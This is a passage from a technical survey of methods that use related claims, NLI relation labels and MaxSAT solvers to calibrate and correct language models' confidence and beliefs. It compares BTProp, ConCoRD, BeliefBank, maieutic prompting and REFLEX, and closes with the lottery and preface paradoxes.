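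*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares agreement among ten sampled answers with the confidence that small Qwen2.5 models stated in words. On 842 questions, agreement had a worse calibration error (0.070 against 0.037) but a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171), because it separated right answers from wrong ones better. The models answered only 28 per cent of the questions correctly, and their stated confidence, after the researchers had calibrated it, stayed close to that average. This kept its calibration error low but made it a poor guide to whether any particular answer was right.

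The method that takes the least compute is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, but small models give high numbers to almost everything. In the same study, 13,121 of 15,000 such answers were 90 or higher. The researchers also let the models choose between answering and passing. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero, so answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8 per cent of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) likewise reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

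The wording of the request can help. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a model asked for a single number can focus on the answer it already prefers. It tests alternatives, such as asking the model to divide a total probability of 1 among several candidate answers, with "None of the above" as one of them. Other prompts, such as those in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), show the model an answer it has already given and ask how likely that answer is to be correct. Correction methods usually have to ask about claims in this way, since the target claim comes from outside the conversation. This is a concern because Kim and Kang found that when they supplied the answer themselves, stated confidence barely distinguished a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

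Neither next-word probabilities nor stated confidence is consistently better calibrated in larger models. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three collections of claims. A measure based on next-word probabilities had the lower calibration error in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and collection, and stated confidence had the lower error in the other 7.

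### Three ways to generate claims

BTProp first tries to split the target into parts. It would turn "the world's largest desert is Antarctica, and it is larger than the Sahara" into one claim about Antarctica's rank and another comparing its size with the Sahara's. If the language model leaves nothing out, the target is true exactly when all of its parts are true, so the program needs no relation model here. The program also replaces pronouns with full names, because a model can't judge "He was born in London" when "he" is unidentified.

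If the target claim has only one part, BTProp can prompt the language model for premises. The model first judges the claim true or false and then gives its reasons. If it judges the claim true, the reasons become supporting premises, and if false, they become contradicting ones. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the claim "eating carrots improves night vision" is judged false, and one reason given is that the belief comes from Second World War propaganda.

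The third strategy is to write corrected versions of the claim, which suits claims that contain a name, date or number. The program turns the claim into a question, samples five answers and prompts the model to rewrite the claim to fit each answer. For "Apple released the first iPhone in 2008", an answer of 2007 gives a new claim that contradicts the target. If an answer agrees with the target, the claim stays the same and counts as support for the target. BTProp sets the confidence in these versions to 1 instead of getting it from the model, which saves queries, and allows for the error in a later calculation.

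Hou and colleagues illustrate this with a false statement about the Nigerian historian Adiele Afigbo. GPT-3.5 split the statement into three parts and was highly confident in the whole and in each part. But when the program asked about Afigbo's date of death, the model produced three statements that contradicted the original. Asked about these directly, it gave them confidences of 0.97, 0.91 and 0.88. If the three dates differ, at most one can be right, so the confidences should add up to no more than 1, but they add up to 2.76.

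When BTProp cannot split a claim, the language model chooses whether to generate premises, corrections, or both. In the prompt, Hou and colleagues recommend corrections for "Mount Everest is 8,848 meters tall" and premises for "eating a balanced diet improves overall health". The program can then generate claims related to the new claims, but the researchers stopped at a depth of two because each further level multiplies the number of queries.

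### Why some generated claims did harm

Hou and colleagues tested each strategy separately on FELM-Science, a collection of model-written answers about science in which annotators had marked the false passages. GPT-3.5 generated the claims and gave the confidences. The table shows AUROC as a percentage, and also AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the statements a method ranks as most doubtful are false.

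| Claims used | AUROC | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw confidence) | 75.5 | 37.2 |
| Parts of the target only | 67.9 | 31.2 |
| Premises only | 70.2 | 30.7 |
| Corrected versions only | 77.4 | 47.5 |
| All three | 79.1 | 52.3 |

Splitting the target alone or adding premises alone gave worse results than no correction. Hou and colleagues conclude that a single strategy is not enough, but they do not explain why these two made results worse. Several possible causes lie in how the program generates the claims.

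The premises depend on the model's first verdict. If the model wrongly judges a claim true, it then writes reasons to support the claim and will probably give those reasons high confidence. BTProp counts these confidences as further evidence, although they come from the same mistake. Its calculation assumes that the premises are independent of one another once we know whether the target claim is true, but a model's errors on one subject are unlikely to be that independent.

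Splitting a claim adds no information about its subject. A model that judges a false statement true may also judge the false part true, as GPT-3.5 did with Afigbo, and the program then has no disagreement to use. A claim that cannot be split gets no related claims.

Some of the loss may come from BTProp sorting each confidence into one of five ranges before using it, rather than from the generated claims. If a target has no related claims, its final score can take only five values, so targets with slightly different raw confidences become tied, which alone can lower AUROC.

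Corrected versions are more useful because they come from a different kind of question. Asking when Apple released the first iPhone makes the model recall a date, whereas asking whether it was in 2008 encourages the model to accept that date. This advantage disappears if the question contains the answer, as does "Was the iPhone first released by Apple in 2007?", the generated question in one of the worked examples for GPT-3.5.

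Splitting can still help as a first step because it isolates the detail that a correction then tests, as it did with Afigbo's date of death. This may explain why using all three strategies together gave the best results. The figures come from one collection and a model that is now several generations old, and Hou and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The gain of 1.9 points in AUROC from corrections alone could be chance, but the gain of more than 10 points in AUC-PR is less likely to be.

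### Asking for reasons on both sides

Wang and colleagues' program prompts the model to explain a claim, first assuming that it is true and then assuming that it is false, so that the reasons don't depend on the model's first verdict. An NLI model estimates the probability that each explanation from one side contradicts each explanation from the other, in both directions. The program subtracts the average of these probabilities from 1 to get a consistency score, so an average of 0.1 gives a score of 0.9.

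A high score means that the explanations agree despite the opposite assumptions. For the claim "the capital of Australia is Sydney", a model that reliably gives the right answer should mention Canberra both times. A model whose explanations follow whichever assumption it is given will contradict itself and get a low score. The method therefore tests how stable the model's answer is. It uses relations among the explanations but doesn't determine how any of them relates to the claim.

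Wang and colleagues combined this score with the one based on next-word probabilities. The combined score had a lower calibration error than stated confidence in all 15 combinations of model and collection. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, the error for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.235 to 0.129. However, the consistency score alone had the lowest error in 9 of the 15 cases, and the combined score in only 5. These figures do not support Wang and colleagues' statement that the combination was best in nearly all settings.

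The score is also flawed because it measures only the absence of contradiction, so two explanations too vague to conflict score high as well. As an example of weak consistency, Wang and colleagues describe an uncertain model that writes "Sydney is often mistaken for the capital due to its prominence" in one explanation and says that Canberra is the capital in the other. These statements are compatible, so they should score well under the paper's formula. A program that relied on the score alone could therefore mistake vague answers for knowledge.

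### Labelling the relations

Most methods label the relations with a relation model trained on natural language inference (NLI). Given a premise and a hypothesis, in that order, the model assigns a probability to each of three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) instructs human raters to choose "entailment" only if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is, "contradiction" only if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be true or false.

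BTProp checks each pair of claims in both directions and combines the two labels, because entailment may hold in only one direction. The examples below use the target claim "Oslo is the capital of Norway".

| Target as premise | Target as hypothesis | Relation | Example of a generated claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment | Equivalence | Norway's capital is Oslo |
| Entailment | Neutral | The target entails the claim | Oslo is in Norway |
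| Neutral | Entailment | The claim entails the target (reverse entailment) | Oslo is Norway's capital and largest city |
| Contradiction in at least one direction | | Contradiction | Bergen is the capital of Norway |
| Neutral | Neutral | None, so BTProp drops the claim | Oslo is a port |

If one claim contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, so a contradiction label in one direction should be enough. But a relation model might label a pair as a contradiction in one direction and an entailment in the other. BTProp then records a contradiction, even though at least one of the labels must be wrong unless one of the claims could never be true.

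ConCoRD, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, labels how pairs of answers to different questions are related. Another small model first turns each question and answer into a statement, and its mistakes also lead to wrong labels. Mitchell and colleagues traced one bad correction to an incorrectly converted statement, which kept the relation model from detecting the necessary relation.

Comparing every pair of claims in a set gives the relation model many chances to make mistakes. Twenty claims make 190 pairs. Suppose 20 of these pairs are related and the model finds 18 of them, but it also wrongly relates 5 per cent of the other 170. It then adds eight or nine false relations to the 18 true ones, so about a third of the relations it reports are false. BTProp reduces this problem by labelling only the pairs that link a claim to the one it was generated from.

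ConCoRD discards any relation whose probability, as estimated by the relation model, falls below a threshold. A higher threshold removes more false relations but also loses more true ones. Mitchell and colleagues chose the threshold by trial on separate questions. It was about 0.86 for BeliefBank's yes/no questions about animals and other things, around 0.8 for questions about images, and between 0.41 and 0.54 for Natural Questions, where the program compared candidate answers with a sentence from a reference text. The exact threshold mattered less than how heavily the program weighted the relations against the original answers.

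### Comparing relation models and types of relation

In 2022 Mitchell and colleagues ran ConCoRD with three relation models. Two were trained on ANLI, a collection of adversarial examples, and one on MNLI, a broader collection. The scores below are F1 for BeliefBank and Natural Questions, and accuracy for ConVQA, the set of questions about images.

| Relation model | BeliefBank | ConVQA | Natural Questions |
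|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-XXL, ANLI | 0.892 | 0.689 | 0.351 |
| RoBERTa-Large, ANLI | 0.931 | 0.706 | 0.344 |
| RoBERTa-Large, MNLI | 0.918 | 0.706 | 0.346 |

No relation model was best on all three datasets. ALBERT-XXL did best on Natural Questions and worst on the other two datasets, though the differences on Natural Questions were tiny. A good score on a general NLI test therefore does not show that a relation model suits a particular subject, and anyone building such a program needs some labelled claims from that subject to choose a model.

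Mitchell and colleagues also removed one type of relation at a time. On BeliefBank, the smaller version of Macaw scored 0.914 with both types, 0.892 with contradictions only and 0.827 with entailments only, which is slightly below its score without any correction. The larger version showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.931 with both, 0.865 with contradictions only and 0.917 with entailments only. On Natural Questions, the type of relation made almost no difference. A program should therefore use both types, since testing one version of Macaw would not have shown which type helped the other more.

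### Where the labels fail

How accurately current models label relations depends on the material. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested ten language models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, on pairs of mathematical statements and found accuracies from 71 to 91 per cent. Most models did very well on entailment and contradiction but often assigned one of those labels to neutral pairs. Llama 3 labelled 35 per cent of the neutral pairs as contradictions. Adding a false relation is more harmful for correction than missing a real one, which loses some information, because the program may change a correct answer to satisfy the false relation.

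These models date from 2024 or earlier, and some newer, much smaller models do well. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), two models with 4 and 8 billion parameters matched the majority label of human raters on more than 90 per cent of text pairs, most of them neutral. They were less accurate where the raters disagreed. Some of that disagreement is unavoidable. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, volunteers given the strict definitions chose the intended label for only 85.6 per cent of the generated pairs. GPT-5 did about as well on the related task in the last section, judging whether a combination of true and false statements was possible.

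Many errors come from rules that hold only most of the time. "Tweety is a bird" does not entail "Tweety can fly", because Tweety may be a penguin, but a relation model may label it an entailment. If the program treats that label as strict, a confidence of 0.99 that Tweety is a bird requires a confidence of at least 0.99 that it can fly. If the rule instead has a probability of 0.9, the minimum is 0.89. The relation model's own probability can't be used as the probability of the rule. A probability of 0.98 for the label "entailment" measures how likely the label is to be right by the standards of the training data, not what share of birds can fly.

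This may help to explain why BeliefBank's hand-collected rules surprisingly did worse than the relation model's labels. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced the labels with the rules, F1 on BeliefBank fell from 0.914 to 0.862 for the smaller Macaw and from 0.931 to 0.905 for the larger. They suggest that detecting and filtering relations may work better than rigidly following rules fixed in advance.

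Two statements can also appear to conflict because they are about different times or things. "Melbourne was Australia's capital in 1901" and "Canberra is Australia's capital" are both true, but a program that ignores the date will find a contradiction. Hou and colleagues describe a similar failure with the target claim that Linux had seen limited adoption compared with Windows and macOS. The language model produced reasonable premises about how widely people use Linux, and BTProp lowered its confidence in the target. But the target may be about personal computers and the premises about cloud computing, in which case they are compatible. Replacing pronouns with full names does not help here, because the original statement never mentions the market.

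The training data may encourage such mistakes. According to *SHALA-LLM* (2026), annotators produced SNLI, a large NLI collection, by reading the caption of a photograph and writing one sentence that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. "A man is asleep" is definitely false given "a man is surfing" only if both sentences are about the same man at the same moment. This assumption is fair for a single photograph, but not for two separate claims about the world.

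A relation model may also label a premise as entailing a claim when it only makes the claim more likely. BTProp's prompt supports the claim that renewable energy will reduce global emissions with the premise that renewable sources produce electricity without emitting carbon dioxide. The premise does not entail the claim, because total energy use might grow faster than renewable supply. Similarly, carrots could improve night vision even if the popular belief that they do began as propaganda. Under the strict definitions both pairs are neutral, so BTProp would drop the premises even though they carry some evidence. If the relation model instead labels the first pair entailment and the second contradiction, BTProp keeps the premises but treats them as conclusive. The three labels cannot represent a premise that raises the probability of a claim from, say, 0.5 to 0.7.

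## Flipping the beliefs that clash most

Once a program has a set of claims, the model's confidence in each, and the relations between them, it has to decide which answers to change. One approach is to remove as much contradiction as possible while changing as little as possible, counting a change to a confident answer as larger than a change to a less confident one. This is a weighted MaxSAT problem. It consists of weighted clauses, each of which is a claim, a negated claim, or several of these joined by "or". A program called a solver looks for the truth values that minimize the total weight of the broken clauses.

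### BeliefBank's clauses

BeliefBank, the system that Kassner and colleagues built around the question-answering model Macaw, turns both answers and relations into weighted clauses. If Macaw answers with a confidence of 0.9 that a poodle is a dog, the clause is "a poodle is a dog" and its weight is 0.9. The rule that dogs have tails becomes "a poodle is not a dog, or a poodle has a tail", which is false only if a poodle is a dog without a tail. This clause has a weight of 0.8. The solver can overturn answers or break rules, and it minimizes the total weight of the clauses it violates.

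In one of their cases, Macaw answered that a pine is a plant and a tree, but also that it is a vertebrate. Suppose its confidences were 0.80, 0.90 and 0.85. Suppose also that the rule "trees are plants" has a weight of 0.8 and the rule "no plant is a vertebrate" a weight of 1. These are the main options:

| Answers changed | Clauses broken | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | No plant is a vertebrate | 1.00 |
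| Plant | The answer "plant", and "trees are plants" | 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60 |
| Plant and tree | Both answers | 0.80 + 0.90 = 1.70 |
| Vertebrate | The answer "vertebrate" | 0.85 |

The solver rejects "a pine is a vertebrate", as it did in the experiment. With these numbers, a program that overturned the less confident of the two clashing answers would have rejected "a pine is a plant" instead. The solver avoids this mistake because it also uses the belief that a pine is a tree.

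Kassner and colleagues tested BeliefBank on 85 animals and plants, using 12,525 statements and 2,612 rules. They selected the rules about properties by hand from ConceptNet, a database of common knowledge, and assumed that neighbouring categories in a hierarchy exclude each other. A solver could satisfy all of these rules by rejecting every claim, so they added weaker rules in the opposite direction, such as "anything with a tail is a dog, a cat or another listed animal with a tail". They chose the weights that gave the best F1 on 1,072 facts about seven other animals and plants.

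### Asking again with earlier beliefs

BeliefBank's second method gives Macaw some of the stored beliefs along with a new question. Macaw wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but it answered no when BeliefBank put "Swallows are not fish" before the question. BeliefBank adds three beliefs each time, choosing those that would clash most with one of the two possible answers. For "Is a poodle an animal?" it might add "a poodle is a dog" and "a poodle is a mammal", since answering no would contradict both.

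The questions arrived in ten batches. After each batch, the solver ran again over all the answers so far. The table shows the scores after the last batch.

| Method | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw's raw answers | 0.693 | 0.725 |
| Asking with random beliefs about the same animal or plant | 0.778 | 0.723 |
| Asking with the most relevant beliefs | 0.795 | 0.810 |
| Solver | 0.858 | 0.960 |
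| Solver and relevant beliefs | 0.866 | 0.970 |

Most of the gain came from the solver, and reminding the model of its own answers added little to it. Reminding the model of random beliefs about the same animal or plant raised F1 by 0.085 without making its answers more consistent, so accuracy can improve for reasons unrelated to consistency. Beliefs about other animals and plants made hardly any difference. Kassner and colleagues speculate that the reminders may help by directing the model's attention to important facts, or by settling ambiguities, such as showing that "swallow" means the bird.

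The order of the questions also mattered. When the researchers collected all the raw answers first and then asked every question again alongside the most relevant answers, F1 reached only 0.745. In the batch version, later questions came with beliefs that had already improved. In a brief test with the solver, a person corrected the wrong beliefs, about six on average, after the first batch. This raised the final F1 and consistency by two percentage points each, beyond the effect of the corrections themselves.

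The gains probably overstate what the solver would achieve elsewhere, because Kassner and colleagues labelled some statements by hand and used the rules to infer the labels of the others. Answers that obey the rules are therefore more likely to match these labels than to match labels made independently of the rules.

### Why the solver sometimes makes things worse

Macaw labeled about 98 per cent of the true statements as true, but only about 54 per cent of the statements it labeled true were true. For example, it labeled the statement that a poodle is a bathroom as true. Rules that exclude one category from another are useful for correcting such a model, because a false statement it has labeled true often clashes with several true ones.

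The solver also made some correct answers wrong. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, and the solver reversed this. Rats catch mice and have tails, and several rules treated such facts as weak signs of being a cat. The combined weight of these rules exceeded that of a strong rule on the other side. For example, five rules with a weight of 0.25 each outweigh one rule with a weight of 1. Adding the weights treats each sign as separate evidence, although many animals that have one of these features also have the others.

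The second device can spread an early mistake. When the program gave Macaw its own earlier wrong answer that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw changed its correct answer that a poodle is a dog.

### ConCoRD's factors

ConCoRD gets its relations from an NLI model instead of a list of rules, and it can choose between several candidate answers to a question. It scores each combination of answers by multiplying factors. Each chosen answer contributes its odds, p / (1 − p), where p is the answer's probability. Each relation contributes 1 if the chosen answers respect it, and otherwise 1 minus the probability that the NLI model gave the relation. ConCoRD must choose exactly one answer to each question, and it looks for the combination with the highest product.

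Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with two questions about capital cities, and the model's most likely answer to both is Tbilisi. Suppose the model gives Tbilisi a probability of 0.55 and Kabul 0.45 for Afghanistan, and Tbilisi 0.9 and another city 0.1 for Georgia. The odds are then 1.22 for Tbilisi and 0.82 for Kabul on the first question, and 9 for Tbilisi and 0.11 for the other city on the second. Suppose also that the NLI model gives a probability of 0.95 that "Tbilisi is the capital of Afghanistan" contradicts "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia".

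| Afghanistan | Georgia | Product of the factors |
|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 1.22 × 9 × 0.05 = 0.55 |
| Kabul | Tbilisi | 0.82 × 9 = 7.36 |
| Tbilisi | Another city | 1.22 × 0.11 = 0.14 |
| Kabul | Another city | 0.82 × 0.11 = 0.09 |

ConCoRD correctly answers Kabul and Tbilisi. Without the contradiction, answering Tbilisi twice would have had the highest score, 11. A MaxSAT solver can do this calculation because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of weights. Keeping Tbilisi twice lowers the sum by 3.0 because it breaks the relation, while switching Afghanistan to Kabul lowers it by only 0.4. For the questions about animals and plants, the solver took less than four milliseconds per question on average.

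A number β between 0 and 1 sets how much the model's own confidence counts relative to the relations. ConCoRD raises the factors for answers to the power β and those for relations to the power 1 − β. At β = 1 it keeps the model's original answers, and at β = 0 it considers only the relations. In the example, β = 0.5 gives the same result as the table, but with β above about 0.88 the program would keep Tbilisi for both countries.

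Mitchell and colleagues chose β by trying different values on separate questions. The best values were 0.75 and 0.80 for the smaller and larger versions of Macaw, and 0.21 and 0.40 for LXMERT and ViLT, which answer questions about images. In both pairs, the more accurate model had the higher value. On Natural Questions, where the program treated the reference text as true, the best values were only about 0.1.

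### When one false consequence overturns a belief

The factors cause a problem for beliefs that entail many other claims. Suppose the model gives a belief a probability of 0.9, so its odds are 9, and each of its consequences has an entailment probability of 0.95. If one consequence is false and stays false, keeping the belief gives 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, while rejecting it gives 1, so the program rejects it. Twenty true consequences would not change this, because each contributes a factor of 1 whether the belief is true or false.

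This is correct if the entailment is strict and the consequence really is false. But the model may also be wrong about the consequence, or the NLI model may have mislabelled the relation. Mitchell and colleagues therefore added an "entailment correction" that favours beliefs with true consequences. The factor stays at 1 when the belief and its consequence are both true and at 0.05 when the belief is true and the consequence false. When the belief is false, the factor is now the square root of 0.05, or about 0.22.

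With one false consequence, keeping the belief gives 0.45 and rejecting it gives 0.22, so the belief is kept. With two, keeping it would give 0.0225 and rejecting it 0.05, so it would be rejected. If a third consequence were true, rejecting the belief would give only 0.011, and it would be kept. The correction raised F1 from 0.886 to 0.931 for the larger Macaw but only from 0.909 to 0.914 for the smaller one. It helped in five of the six combinations of models that Mitchell and colleagues compared, and slightly reduced accuracy in the sixth.

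### ConCoRD's results

On BeliefBank's questions, ConCoRD raised the smaller Macaw's F1 from 0.831 to 0.914 and its consistency from 0.835 to 0.920. It raised the larger version's F1 from 0.855 to 0.931. Kassner and colleagues also used the smaller Macaw, but its raw F1 was much lower in their tests, perhaps because of how they worded the questions. The final scores of the two systems are therefore not comparable.

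ConCoRD raised accuracy on questions about images from 65.6 to 70.6 per cent for LXMERT and from 78.4 to 80.4 per cent for ViLT. It chose between each model's two most likely answers, so perfect choices would have given at most 82.4 per cent for LXMERT and 88.2 per cent for ViLT. On Natural Questions, it raised F1 by between 0.014 and 0.019.

These figures are the net result of many good and bad changes. With the larger Macaw, ConCoRD corrected 723 wrong answers on BeliefBank's questions and made 277 right ones wrong. The share of harmful changes was about 29 per cent both with LXMERT and on Natural Questions. In one of the failures with images, the model gave a wrong answer very high confidence, and ConCoRD changed a correct answer to agree with it.

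Hand-written rules gave a lower F1 than detected relations, although they made the smaller Macaw's answers slightly more consistent with one another, at 0.934. The lower F1 is surprising because the rules had helped to produce the answer key. A fixed list may treat rules with exceptions too strictly. The NLI model compared the claims directly, so it may also have found useful relations missing from the list, which contained only 388 pairs of mutually exclusive categories. Some of those pairs may also have been wrong, because neighbouring categories can overlap. Mitchell and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

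### Explanations for both answers

BeliefBank and ConCoRD need someone to supply the questions whose answers they compare. *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) starts from a single claim and has GPT-3 write the related claims. It prompts GPT-3 to explain why the claim is true and why it is false. One explanation for "war cannot have a tie" was that a war always has a victor and a loser. The program then treats each explanation as a new claim and prompts GPT-3 to explain it in turn.

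Many of the explanations are unreliable, so the program asks GPT-3 whether each one is true and whether its negation is true. It uses an explanation only if the two answers are opposite. GPT-3 failed this test on "one is a number that comes before zero" because it also accepted that one comes after zero. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports the same fault in a much later model, Llama 2 70B, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not.

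The program stops extending a branch when an explanation passes, and it removes branches that end in an explanation that fails. The weight of a trusted explanation depends on the gap between the probabilities of "true" that the model gives to the explanation and to its negation. If these are 0.9 and 0.1, the weight is (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. If they are 0.9 and 0.4, it is 0.38. An NLI model finds entailments and contradictions among all the claims, and a MaxSAT solver chooses the truth values. Only the explanations at the ends of branches have weights of their own, so GPT-3's direct answer about the target claim does not affect the result.

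Jung and colleagues compared this method with asking GPT-3 directly and with a majority vote over 20 sampled explanations. The table gives accuracy as a percentage. Com2Sense and CSQA 2.0 test common sense, and CREAK contains claims about people, places and other things.

| Method | Com2Sense | CSQA 2.0 | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 58.1 | 54.1 | 60.3 |
| Majority vote | 61.4 | 60.8 | 70.5 |
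| Maieutic prompting | 72.5 | 69.5 | 85.2 |

The tree contained at most 18 explanations, so the gain over the vote did not come from generating more of them. On Com2Sense, a tree with only one level of explanations scored 61.3 per cent, about the same as the vote. A second level raised the score to 72.5 per cent, and a third added nothing. Accuracy fell to 65.6 per cent when Jung and colleagues estimated the relations from GPT-3's own probabilities instead of using the NLI model.

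### Consistency without better answers

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called REFLEX. It builds a belief graph for each multiple-choice question, with more than 350 claims on average. A single model, Entailer, writes the claims, rates its confidence in each and judges whether they support one another.

In one example, the question was whether a giraffe or a spider gives live birth. When asked about each separately, the model accepted both and was more confident about the spider. REFLEX prompted it for reasons. For the giraffe, it gave "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal", and for the spider, "rodents give live birth" and "a spider is a rodent". The graph also linked each claim to its negation, and the model accepted both "spiders give live birth" and its negation. The solver removed this contradiction by rejecting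 the claim that spiders give live birth.

REFLEX can use rules with several premises, which a relation model that compares two sentences at a time can't supply. The giraffe rule becomes the single clause "a giraffe is not a mammal, or mammals do not give live birth, or giraffes give live birth." Other clauses require at least one answer option to be true and discourage more than one from being true.

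On three collections of science questions, consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, but accuracy hardly changed.

| Collection | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

The results do not show why accuracy stayed the same, but the source of the relations may be part of the reason. In BeliefBank they came from people, and in ConCoRD and maieutic prompting they came from a separate NLI model. REFLEX got its claims, confidences and rules from one model, so a mistaken belief could come with mistaken reasons to support it. The model gave high confidence to two false claims, that a river delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir can always provide fresh water, and together they led the solver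 to change a correct answer about deltas. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3's own estimates of the relations still gave better results than its direct answers.

The comparison also left REFLEX less room to improve accuracy. Without the graph, Entailer already chose only the option it was most confident in, so it never gave two contradictory options as its final answer. Many of the contradictions REFLEX removed were among supporting claims that do not affect the accuracy score.

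Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30 per cent of cases, the model had failed to generate a rule needed to reach the right answer. For example, when asked what a human can't survive losing, the system chose a lung because the graph lacked the rule that a person can live with one lung. In another 30 per cent or so, the solver failed to correct false beliefs. Bad rules caused about 10 per cent of the errors. For example, the model generated the rule that if some people don't mind not moving for an hour, and breathing is a kind of movement, then some people don't mind not breathing for an hour. The remaining causes included ambiguous statements and questions with more than one valid answer.

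### Newer versions of the idea

The results so far come from papers published between 2021 and 2023, which tested much weaker models than current ones. Newer models still contradict themselves. In *ChaosBench-Logic* (2026), models answered more than 90 per cent of single questions about chaotic systems correctly but were much less consistent over several turns of conversation. ConsistencyBench's repair, described earlier, also worked on recent models, with modest gains in accuracy.

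In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and other open models on 390 cases, such as scheduling problems. Each case has a set of premises and several questions about whether a statement follows from the premises, contradicts them or is undetermined. Their program translates each answer into a logical formula and uses a solver to check whether it fits the premises and earlier answers. If it does not, the solver identifies a group of answers that clash, and the model tries to revise them. After two failed attempts, the program changes the latest answer to "unknown".

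This raised the share of DeepSeek-R1's answer sets that were consistent from 56 to 94 per cent. Accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent, slightly below the 86 per cent from a majority vote over 20 samples, though the vote took almost twice as long. A program could remove every contradiction by always answering "unknown", which commits the model to nothing, but Salla and colleagues report that the share of such answers barely changed. However, they give DeepSeek-R1's original accuracy as 80 per cent in one table and 68 per cent in another, and they contradict themselves about whether solvers checked all the labels or only a sample. The premises also determine the correct answers in these cases, so we can learn little from the results about correcting factual beliefs.

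Two other works divide the claims into an accepted group and a rejected one. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (Huntsman, 2025) has a language model extract claims from a text and rate how consistent each related pair is, from −1 to 1. A program then looks for the division that best separates inconsistent claims and keeps consistent ones together. Swapping the two groups does not change the score, so the program needs further information to decide which group to accept. Ratings of pairs also miss contradictions that involve three claims. *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) outlines a weighted MaxSAT version that would include them, but concludes that this is not yet practical because the usual translations into clauses do not preserve the weights.

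### Whether all beliefs should be consistent

These methods treat every contradiction as a cost. Two puzzles from philosophy suggest that some inconsistent sets of beliefs are reasonable.

Henry Kyburg presented the lottery paradox in 1961. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. Someone who accepts any claim with a probability above 0.99 will therefore believe of each ticket that it will lose, while also knowing that one ticket will win. These beliefs can't all be true, even though there is excellent evidence for each.

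David Makinson published the preface paradox in 1965. Suppose an author's book makes 100 independent claims, each with a 0.95 probability of being true. The probability that all of them are true is 0.95^100, or about 0.006. The author should expect about five errors, but he doesn't know where they are. It seems reasonable for him to accept each claim and still admit in the preface that at least one is false.

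A MaxSAT solver would handle this badly. If each claim has a weight of 0.95 and "at least one claim is false" has a weight of 0.994, the solver would restore consistency by rejecting one arbitrary claim, because that gives up the least weight. But that claim is almost certainly true. The author could expect 95 of his 100 verdicts to be right before the change, and only 94.1 afterwards. In the lottery, the solver would likewise pick an arbitrary ticket as the winner.

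Ordinary yes/no answers can raise the same problem. If fourteen independent premises each have a probability of 0.95, the probability that all of them are true is 0.49. A model that answers yes to any claim above 0.5 will therefore answer yes to each premise but no to the claim that they are all true. These answers are inconsistent even though the model's probabilities are coherent.

Kyburg responded by giving up the principle that someone who accepts two claims must also accept their conjunction. This permits the author's beliefs but not every contradiction. If someone's probabilities are coherent and he accepts only claims above 0.95, any 20 of the claims he accepts can be true together, because their uncertainties add up to less than 1. A contradiction among 20 or fewer would therefore show that his probabilities are incoherent, but one that involves all 100 would not. With a threshold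 of 0.5, the guarantee covers only pairs. Contradictions in small groups of confident answers, such as those about the pine, are therefore much better grounds for correction than inconsistency across hundreds of claims.

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory of belief, which he developed in the 2010s, keeps both consistency and the rule about conjunctions. On this theory, all of a person's beliefs follow from a single proposition that is stable, meaning that its probability would stay above one half if he learned anything compatible with it. In the lottery, "ticket 1 will lose" is not stable, because its probability would drop to exactly one half if he learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2. So he should not believe that any particular ticket will lose, however many tickets there are.

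If the author considers all 100 claims at once, the same condition does not permit him to believe any one of them. The strongest belief it permits is that they are not all false. Leitgeb answers that belief depends on which possibilities a person is distinguishing. When the author considers one claim by itself, the only possibilities are that it is true or false, and a probability of 0.95 is enough for belief. Critics find it odd that he should lose this belief merely by thinking about the rest of the book. In a correction program, the verdict on a target claim could then depend on how many other claims the program had generated.

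The philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended a simpler reply, which is to keep the probabilities and do without yes/no beliefs. The author gives each claim 0.95 and the whole book 0.006, and nothing needs correcting. A program that has to answer yes or no can apply a threshold to the target claim at the end and leave the related claims as probabilities. To do this, it must calculate the target's probability as well as the best combination of truth values. In the example of the capitals, the solver returns only the answer "Kabul", but dividing the sum of the products for the two combinations with Kabul by the total for all four gives Kabul a probability of 0.92. The two calculations can disagree. If the best combination has a probability of 0.4 and makes the target true, while two others have 0.3 each and make it false, a solver accepts the target although it is probably false.

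## Computing the target claim's probability from a tree of related claims

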